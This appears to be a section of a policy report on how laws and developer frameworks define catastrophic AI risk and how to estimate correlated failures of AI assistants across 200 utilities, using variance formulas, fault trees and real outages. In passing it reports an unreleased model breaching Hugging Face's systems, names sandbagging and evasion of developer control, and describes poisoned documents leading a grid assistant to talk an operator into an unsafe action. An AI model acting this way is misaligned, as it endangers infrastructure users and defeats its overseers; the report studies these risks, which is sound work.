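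Two other conditions narrow the definition considerably. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the incident must involve a frontier model, which is a foundation model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, doing at least one of the following:

- Giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
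- Evading the control of its developer or user.

The slow case does not meet the definition because it is not a single incident. The sudden case causes enough deaths, but giving bad advice that an operator reads and accepts is not one of the kinds of conduct in the definition. If model A had broken into the utilities' networks without human oversight and caused the same outage, the case would qualify. The act's introductory findings include concerns about malfunctions as well as malicious use, but an ordinary malfunction does not meet the definition, however many people it kills.

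According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability, with a threshold of 100 people. A later California State Assembly committee analysis gives the final terms as 50 people and a single incident. The change lowered the threshold for a disaster but removed the words that might have covered a series of smaller harms. Even the earlier draft would probably not have covered the alarm bias, because nobody planned it and it involves no dangerous capability.

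New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definition as California's law. The act originally used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with California's threshold of 50 people, its single-incident requirement and its three kinds of conduct. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

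Both states require developers to report some incidents far below these thresholds, including a single bodily injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither utility case involves a loss of control, so developers would not have to report either one.

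California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year from January 2027 and recommend any changes needed. It does not require the same review for the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's act lets the office that administers it recommend updates to any part of the act in its annual reports from 2028.

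### How developers choose risks to track

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for managing capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability must meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk is "net new" if people could not already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI.

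The slow case is neither severe enough nor instantaneous, and it isn't new, since cities neglected poorer districts long before they had AI. The outage is sudden enough, but 60 deaths is far below the severity threshold. Even a larger outage would fit poorly, because OpenAI tracks capabilities, and the cold-spell error is a failure of capability. Jackson and colleagues describe a different approach by Wisakanto and others, in which analysts look for hazards from both a system's competence and its incompetence.

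The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has Research Categories for threats OpenAI cannot yet assess well, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The first version also scored models on whether their output affected users' beliefs, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

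Legal requirements have partly brought that concern back. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company's own criteria can therefore cover fewer harms than the scope it adopts for regulators.

OpenAI is changing the framework but does not seem to have published a replacement, so the five criteria from 2025 are the latest available. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still used the framework to rate the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier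 AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety cases and reviews at each stage of development, but these concern how OpenAI controls risks more than how it selects them.

Anthropic set a similar threshold in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. Both utility cases are too small to meet this definition, and the operators' involvement would make it harder to claim that a model directly caused the harm. Anthropic has since revised the policy substantially, so the table lists this definition as historical.

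| Definition | Slow bias | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues' scale | Counts, at High or above | Counts, at Very high |
| EU AI Act | Arguable: the link to high-impact capabilities is weak | Arguable, for the same reason |
| EU Code of Practice | Not a named risk; a developer could add it | Not a named risk; a developer could add it, with a stronger case |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Does not count: no single incident and no listed conduct | Does not count: no listed conduct |
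| OpenAI's five criteria | Does not count: too small, not new and not sudden | Does not count: too few deaths |
| Anthropic's 2023 definition | Does not count: too small | Does not count: too small |

### Narrow or broad

A legislature has good reason to prefer a narrow definition, because developers have to be able to tell what the law covers. Both state laws, for example, prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If that term covered every harm to society, a developer would have to consider whether almost any description of its product broke the law.

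A narrow scope also fits what a developer can test and change. Before release, a developer can check whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon and withhold the model if it does, but it cannot measure repair times in 120 cities. These laws leave out bias, but other laws regulate it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

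In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". That restriction is almost the opposite of Barrett and colleagues' instruction to keep scenarios that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address the objection, since they let the company study a threat before it has a good test for it. They do not help with the slow case, which anyone with the repair records could measure but which fails the other criteria.

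Narrow scopes can also reinforce one another. Jackson and colleagues limit their research agenda to catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. They exclude algorithmic bias and labour displacement because current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables in the full range of AI risks. But if researchers develop methods mainly for the risks that laws and companies already track, the other risks will remain hard to estimate, which will then seem to justify leaving them out.

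A narrow scope is easiest to justify when a finding has legal consequences or stops a release. It is much harder to justify for the first search, when adding a scenario to a register takes little work and omitting one can leave it unnoticed for years. A regulator responsible for the utilities could therefore start with Barrett and colleagues' scale, count harm to every district over ten years, and add up the results for all 120 control rooms. It could then mark the few entries that meet a legal definition and send each of the others to whoever can act on it. The cold-spell error would go to the developer of model A and its four vendors. The repair delays would go to the utilities, which hold the records, with an instruction to compare districts every year.

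## Estimating how often AI systems fail together

To estimate how often 40 alarm assistants will give bad advice on the same night, a regulator needs to know how often each one does so and how strongly their failures are correlated. Correlated failures occur together more often than independent failures would. Engineers call them common-cause failures when they have a shared cause, such as the same model, update or supplier.

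### Why separate models make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause is a shared base model, since the four vendors' assistants all inherit model A's faults. But switching to model B may not help, because models from different companies also have much in common.

Much of the training data for different AI systems overlaps because developers collect text from the same public websites. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how shared data can make models fail on the same cases. In their example, a dataset happens to contain nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, so every model trained on it may reject applicants from that group.

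The same could happen with alarms. Suppose one alarm record in 10,000 shows the cold-spell pattern, and a vendor trains on 10,000 records. The chance that the pattern never appears is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If four vendors use the same records, the chance that none of their models was trained on the pattern is still 37 per cent. If each vendor collects its own 10,000 records, the chance falls to 0.37<sup>4</sup>, or just under 2 per cent. Retraining on the same records cannot supply the missing example, although Cohen and colleagues show that it can reduce errors that come from chance in training.

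Developers also use similar training methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that this trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models can also learn the same conventions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which four models all gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, but the answer key used energy per gram.

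Some developers train one model on another's output, and the new model can learn the old one's mistakes along with its skills. *Culture in the Code* (2026) describes earlier research by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lose the variety of the original data. Such models could lose rare details, such as an unusual sequence of alarms.

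Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. An input that misleads one model sometimes misleads others that have learned similar associations, and poisoned data on a public website can reach every developer that collects it. An attacker who had studied only model A might therefore also affect some of the 80 utilities that use models B and C.

### The effect of correlation on 200 utilities

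In this example, each of the 200 assistants has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, meaning that it gives dangerous advice at least once. This figure and the correlations below are invented. The number of assistants is n, the chance of failure is p, and the correlation between any two assistants' failures is ρ (rho), which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

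The expected number of failures is np, or 2 a month, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number varies from month to month, does depend on it. Each assistant contributes p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p), so the total is:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent failures, the variance is 1.98 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 1.4. If ρ is 0.1, the expression in square brackets becomes 20.9, the variance rises to 41.4 and the standard deviation to 6.4. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect because there are so many pairs.

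To estimate the chance of a particularly bad month, which the formula does not give, an analyst needs a model of how the failures are distributed. In a beta-binomial model, each month has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and the assistants then fail independently with that probability. The probability is low in most months and high in a few, perhaps because of the weather. A mean of 1 per cent and a ρ of 0.1 correspond to beta parameters of 0.09 and 8.91.

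| Monthly result for 200 assistants | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Chance of no failures | 13% | 45% | 75% |
| Chance of 20 or more failures | About 3 in 100 trillion | 0.27% | 2.75% |

With a ρ of 0.1, 20 or more assistants would fail together about once every three years. If their failures were independent, this would essentially never happen. Correlation also makes months without failures more common. Any three-month period has a 42 per cent chance of passing without a failure, compared with 0.24 per cent under independence, so a regulator could easily mistake a good quarter for evidence that the assistants are safe.

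In practice, ρ is an average over different kinds of pair. Of the 19,900 pairs of utilities, 8,800 share a model. If the correlation is 0.2 for those pairs and 0.02 for the others, the average is about 0.1. Spreading the utilities evenly over ten models would cut the average to 0.037 and the standard deviation from 6.4 to 4.1. This assumes that failures of different models are only weakly correlated. If the correlation were 0.1 for every pair, using more models would not reduce either figure.

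### When the backup fails too

A utility might install a second assistant, built on model B, to check the first. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection such a backup provides. It divides each system's chance of failure, p, into a share β (beta) from causes that disable both systems and a share 1 − β from causes that affect only one. The chance that both fail is approximately:

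βp + [(1 − β)p]<sup>2</sup>

Suppose that each assistant has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a month and that 10 per cent of this comes from shared causes. The chance that both fail in the same month is 0.001 + 0.009<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.108 per cent. This is nearly 11 times the 0.01 per cent chance if their failures were independent. If all 200 utilities had such a pair, the utilities would average 2.6 double failures a year between them, instead of one every four years.

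A second backup would barely help, because the shared causes would still disable all three systems together in about 0.1 per cent of months. The utility would do better to reduce β, for example by using a backup that doesn't rely on a language model, such as the old alarm panel.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every system, which fits a faulty update better than a cold spell. This assumption matters a great deal when there are many systems. With a p of 1 per cent and a β of 10 per cent, the correlation between any two assistants is again about 0.1. Under this model, 20 or more of the 200 would fail in only about 0.1 per cent of months, and in those months all 200 would fail. Under the beta-binomial model, a month with 20 or more failures is 27 times as likely, but there is practically no chance of losing all 200. The mean and the correlation are therefore not enough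 to predict the worst month, so an assessor should try both models.

### How often models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

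When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent at random, because most of those questions have ten options. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they had neither in common. The supplier's name is an unreliable guide to whether two models will make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

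Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which firms use language models to rank real CVs and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same people and 75 per cent of applicants would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20 per cent still got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models' rankings were not independent.

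They then ran a fuller simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each of which could hire one person. Correlation had a benefit here, because under a single shared model the applicants who received offers tended to receive several and so ended up with employers they preferred. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike. Utilities could face a similar trade-off, because replacing model A with a less accurate but more distinctive model might reduce simultaneous failures while increasing the total number of failures.

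Two accurate models often agree because both are right, and Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for this. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A basic similarity score subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by 1 minus the expected agreement. Two models with that accuracy that matched on 91 per cent of questions would score 0.5. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The researchers calculated it for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

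The same paper raises doubts about using one model to check another. All nine models that acted as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. If model B reviews model A's advice, it may approve the errors it would have made itself.

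Spiro (2026) tested forecasting in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three forecasts with that mean correlation is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3.

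Some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, since the questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78, so these questions did not produce the result. However, this method would miss a leak that reached only one or two models.

A bigger problem is that forecasters' errors on the same question all depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will always have identical errors, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore reflect events that were hard to predict. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that unpredictability does not explain all of it.

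Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had shown a pattern of bias across subjects similar to the one Spiro found in the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it was based on only five subject areas. But if models do learn biases from people, an operator could be fooled by the same alarms that fool the assistant.

Most of the models in these three studies are now out of date, but newer ones still share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They scored each pair's agreement on wrong answers from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum possible). Pairs with the most similar writing patterns, measured by how well their answers compressed together, scored 0.167, while the least similar pairs scored 0.086. A utility might use this compression test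 to choose a backup, though Tieman and Markou have not yet checked whether doing so makes a combined system more reliable.

Taking a vote among several models does not necessarily correct their shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but correct answers were often outvoted.

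None of these figures can be used as ρ in the 200-utility calculation. If two models choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of their joint failures, this says nothing about how often they both fail. To estimate ρ, an assessor needs to run the same cases through both systems and count joint failures. For two systems with the same failure rate:

ρ = (share of cases where both fail − p<sup>2</sup>) ÷ [p(1 − p)]

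Suppose a regulator replays 10,000 old alarms, and models A and B each give dangerous advice on 100 of them. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one alarm. If both fail on 11, the per-alarm correlation between their failures, ρ, is (0.0011 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.0099, or about 0.1. The monthly figure also depends on how many control rooms get the same kind of alarm in the same month.

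### Shared flaws or hard questions

Even a careful count can be hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 alarms are difficult, and that each model independently fails on 10 per cent of those and none of the others. Each model again fails on 100 alarms, and both fail on about 10. This gives a ρ of 0.09, almost the same as before, even though the models have no flaw in common.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this problem affects much of the earlier evidence. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Claims of monoculture depend on a baseline, the amount of agreement that independent models would show. Kim and colleagues, who included Garg, assumed that independent models would choose at random among wrong answers, while Goel and colleagues allowed for each model's accuracy.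 Neither baseline allowed for some questions being harder than others.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards, using item response theory to account for question difficulty. This method from educational testing estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had thought difficulty unimportant because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

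The models may still not be independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common. The correlation between these models seemed to vanish when the researchers analysed only them, then reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They could not settle whether the models on HELM were independent. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had developed them and how, and the researchers took this as evidence of some real monoculture.

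Other studies give mixed evidence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended mostly on one small model, and only a marginal excess remained after further checks. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.84 within one group of models after controlling for how badly models did on each question. Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is, but not for how likely models are to get a question wrong, so question difficulty could explain some of the excess they found.

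The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator that wants to know how many control rooms will fail in a freezing month should use the raw rate of joint failure, without adjusting for difficulty, because the weather makes the alarms hard for everyone at once. For a utility choosing a backup, the cause of the correlation matters more. If models A and B fail together because they were trained on the same records, a model with different training data could help. If the sensors don't provide enough information for any model to interpret the alarm, the utility needs better sensors or an engineer on call.

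### What an assessor should report

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their choice of models, questions and baselines, compare the results under several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences. For the utilities, a useful report would include:

- **The test itself.** The report should define a failure, state the period, and explain the choice of models and alarms. A test that covers only the four vendors' versions of model A could mistake their shared faults for difficult alarms.
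- **Raw counts.** Readers need to know how often each system failed and how often they failed together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to choose the same wrong answers with high confidence, but one comparison had only 12 shared failures and was not statistically significant. At one joint failure per 1,000 alarms, a regulator would need to replay about 10,000 alarms to see ten.
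- **At least two baselines.** One should allow only for accuracy and another should also allow for difficulty. If they give very different answers, the assessor should look for an explanation, such as a group of models with the same origin.
- **A manual check of the joint failures.** Of the six unanimous errors that *LLMs as a Jury* examined, two were correct answers that the grading software had rejected because of their format. The opposite mistake is also possible. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by different models often failed different tests because of the same underlying fault.
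- **A range for the worst month.** With a ρ between 0.02 and 0.1, the beta-binomial model predicts 20 or more failures somewhere between once every 31 years and once every three years. The report should add a separate estimate for a faulty update to model A, which could affect all 120 utilities that depend on it.

The vendors could narrow that range by letting the regulator replay the same alarms through every version of all three models. No vendor can do this alone, because each has access only to its own model.

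## Following a shared failure through critical infrastructure

A regulator that knows how often alarm assistants fail together still has to work out which control rooms receive the bad advice, which services depend on those control rooms, and what staff can use instead. The team first maps what each operator depends on, then separates failures that share a cause from failures that spread, lists the fallbacks, and checks whether they depend on the same things as the system they replace.

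### Mapping the 200 utilities

A utility's records usually name only the vendor. The map also has to include the foundation model and its version, the cloud provider whose computers run it, and everyone who can change the model or those computers. AI developers do not always own the computers they use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 processors, from SpaceX, whose chatbot Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude. A map that listed only the developers would show Claude and Grok as unrelated.

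Suppose that the four vendors using model A have 45, 35, 25 and 15 customers, and that models A and B run in the same cloud region, a group of data centres that one provider operates in one area. A bad release from the largest vendor then reaches 45 control rooms, a fault in model A reaches 120, and an outage of the cloud region reaches 170. Operators would notice the outage because their assistants would stop working, but they might not notice the fault in model A, because the 120 affected assistants would keep giving advice and only some of it would be wrong.

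Both of these are common-cause failures. In a cascade, by contrast, one system's failure brings down others that depend on it. For example, bad advice at an electricity utility cuts power to a pumping station, and a water utility that uses model C loses pressure. To tell the two apart, the team can imagine repairing the first system instantly. If the others would have failed anyway, they share a cause. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Using a different model protects a control room from model A's faults, but the water utility already uses a different model and needs a battery at the pumping station.

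The third and fourth steps concern fallbacks. Each of these four looks like a separate safeguard until the team asks what it shares with the assistant:

| Fallback | What it may share with an assistant on model A |
|---|---|
| A second vendor's assistant, also on model A | The model's faults and its updates |
| An assistant on model B | The cloud region and some of the same training data |
| An engineer on call | A telephone network that the same storm has cut |
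| The old alarm panel | The sensors that supply both |

The telephone is a weak fallback because a power cut can also disable communications networks. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) used American outage records from 2015 to 2023 to choose regions that repeatedly suffer severe power cuts, then simulated how failures there would spread between power and communications networks. In the high-impact scenarios, communications equipment failed at 2.5 times the rate of the power network's junctions. The study does not involve AI and its cascades are simulated, but the utilities could easily be unable to reach their engineer during a severe power cut. Three regional scenarios accounted for 54.4 per cent of the weighted impact, so a regulator might first pay for radios or on-site engineers in the few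 places that storms hit repeatedly.

Utilities that switch to the same backup model also share its capacity. If all 120 utilities switched from model A to model B on the same night, model B would have to serve 170 control rooms instead of 50. Staff also need enough practice to manage without any assistant.

### Working backwards and forwards from a fault

A fault tree is built like an attack tree, but its branches are breakdowns instead of an attacker's steps. Suppose a utility buys assistants from two vendors, both running on model A. The unwanted result is a month in which both assistants fail. Each vendor's own software has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a month, and so does model A.

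Model A belongs under both assistants' boxes in the tree, so its failure alone can cause the unwanted result, which has a probability of about 1.01 per cent. An analyst who treats the two boxes as separate would multiply their 2 per cent chances of failure and get 0.04 per cent, about 25 times too low. Engineers find such mistakes by listing the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the result. The two in this tree are both vendors' software failing together and model A failing. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure, so model A remains one despite the second contract.

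An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event and branching each time something could make the outcome better or worse. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch.

Suppose, using invented figures, that model A's supplier releases a faulty update 0.2 times a year. In 30 per cent of cases, nobody notices the fault for an hour. In 10 per cent of those, the hour coincides with a storm, when the control rooms most need good advice. The yearly frequency of this worst branch is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or about once in 167 years.

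The 10 per cent would be reasonable if storms had nothing to do with the fault. But the update may spoil the assistant's advice only on unusual sequences of alarms, and storms may cause most of those sequences. The fault could then go unnoticed through weeks of calm weather and appear in the next storm. If this raises the coincidence to 50 per cent, the frequency becomes 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 a year, or about once in 33 years.

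| Outcome of a faulty update | Yearly frequency, 10% coincidence | Yearly frequency, 50% coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices within an hour | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nobody notices, in calm weather | 0.054 | 0.03 |
| Nobody notices, during a storm | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The middle and right-hand columns assume that the supplier is equally careful and the operators equally alert. The fivefold difference comes entirely from dropping the assumption that the fault and the storm are independent. An analyst with limited time should therefore examine that link first, since correcting the rate of faulty updates from 0.2 to 0.25 would raise the answer by only a quarter.

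The other branch may also depend on the weather. During a storm, operators have dozens of alarms to handle and less time to question the advice. If they missed the fault 60 per cent of the time in storms, the original 0.006 would double to 0.012. Each probability in an event tree has to be conditional on everything earlier on the branch, so an average over all conditions is often wrong.

Each branch also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces much larger disasters as chains of transitions and barriers, and notes that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. It declines to estimate a probability of extinction. The probabilities in the utilities' tree are easier to estimate. The supplier's release history could inform the 0.2, a drill with a deliberately faulty assistant could measure the 30 per cent, and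 a replay of old storm alarms would show whether the coincidence is nearer 10 or 50.

### How much anyone has observed

The broadest recent survey of this subject, *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), is a "systematisation of knowledge", a paper that organises the findings of a field. It reviews 226 sources on advanced AI in infrastructure such as energy, water, transport and finance, and sorts the risks into five dynamics: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways into a system, propagation between systems, loss of control, and the capacity to respond.

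Thapa and colleagues describe four mechanisms by which a failure can spread. First, AI adds links to infrastructure that was already interdependent, so an attacker who distorts a demand forecast might also disturb the equipment that protects the grid. Second, automated systems can pass on an error before anyone has time to investigate it. Third, when operators share a model, one upstream compromise reaches many of them at the same time. This is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, although the paper discusses it under the same heading. Fourth, automatic protection systems can react to one another and amplify a disturbance that each was supposed to dampen.

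Very little of this rests on observed events. Only 23 of the 226 sources deal with propagation, compared with 157 on capabilities, and Thapa and colleagues call the evidence sparse. They describe no actual incident in which an AI failure spread from one infrastructure operator to another. Their fullest example, which is close to the utilities case, is also hypothetical. In it, an attacker alters documents that a grid operator's assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action and persuades a tired operator to take it. The mechanisms are plausible, and a team can use them to look for missing links in its map, but not to estimate how often such failures would occur.

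Thapa and colleagues think such cascades are hard to observe, so the lack of recorded cases is only weakly reassuring. A utility investigating a power cut may log "operator error" without recording that the operator followed an AI assistant's advice.

One of their recommendations would directly improve the event tree. They suggest measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, including the time to check the alert, get approval and confirm that the fix worked. Suppose an operator notices bad advice after 20 minutes, the vendor takes 30 more to confirm it, and the supplier takes another 40 to restore the old version of model A. This case falls in the first row of the table because someone noticed the problem within an hour, but the bad advice continues for an hour and a half.

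### Evidence from real outages

Ordinary software has better-documented cases of shared dependence. The first four events in the table are analogies. The fifth involved AI services, but no company attributed it to a model giving wrong answers.

| Event | Cause | Reach | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update to security software crashed Windows | About 8.5 million computers, including those of airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 99% of the affected software running again after ten days |
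| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | Two automated processes conflicted and left a database's address record empty | Banks, government websites and messaging apps | About 3 hours for the database and 15 for everything that depended on it |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | A faulty configuration change in the service that directs web traffic | Airlines, retailers and the Scottish Parliament's voting system | Over 8 hours; Microsoft restored an earlier configuration |
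| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized file crashed software that handles web traffic | Many websites, including ChatGPT and X | About 3 hours for most traffic and 6 for full recovery |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | A routing error, an infrastructure problem and a data-centre outage respectively | Users of the chatbots, and of products that rely on their models | Roughly half an hour to three and a half hours; companies restored service the same day |

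The CrowdStrike outage is the closest analogy to a faulty update to model A. The company sent the same file to customers worldwide at once, and it made the software read data that was not there. Less than 1 per cent of Windows computers crashed, but many belonged to organisations that the public depends on. Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. How quickly a supplier corrects an update is therefore a poor guide to how long its customers will be disrupted.

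CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages. Model A's supplier could do the same by updating 6 of the 120 control rooms first and waiting a day. This would catch a fault that shows up immediately, but one that only a storm exposes would probably pass the trial and reach the other 114.

The Amazon outage combined both kinds of failure. Inside the company, the failure cascaded from the database to other services that needed it, some of which took most of the day to recover. For the banks and government departments outside, the outage was a common cause of failure. At Cloudflare, the oversized file exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that read it. This could be mistaken for an AI failure because the file supplied a machine-learning system that detects automated traffic, but that system did not misjudge anything. The outage also took down ChatGPT, so an operator who relied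 on it would have lost access because of a company not named in a contract with OpenAI.

Claude and Grok began to fail at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time on 3 September 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). ChatGPT followed about an hour later. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely affect all three services at once. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, traced its outage to its Memphis computing centre and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic leases computers from SpaceXAI, so it may have been one of these partners, but it had not confirmed this. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly established a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT,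 Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages were a coincidence or had an unseen shared dependency. A careful analyst would mark a possible link between Claude and Grok on the map, but would not link either to ChatGPT without more evidence.

A clearer cascade that morning affected Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies. Cursor blamed its problems on the failures of Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Complaints about Google's Gemini also rose, although Google did not confirm a full outage. Some of those complaints may have come from people who had switched to Gemini when their usual service failed, which is the capacity problem that model B would face.

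Outages of AI services have become frequent enough that some will overlap by chance. The internet-monitoring company Ookla counted 6 days of severe disruption across four major AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. In April 2026, Claude had been available for about 98 per cent of the previous 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack*. That is roughly 43 hours of downtime, whereas the "five nines" standard that large companies have long relied on allows about five minutes a year.

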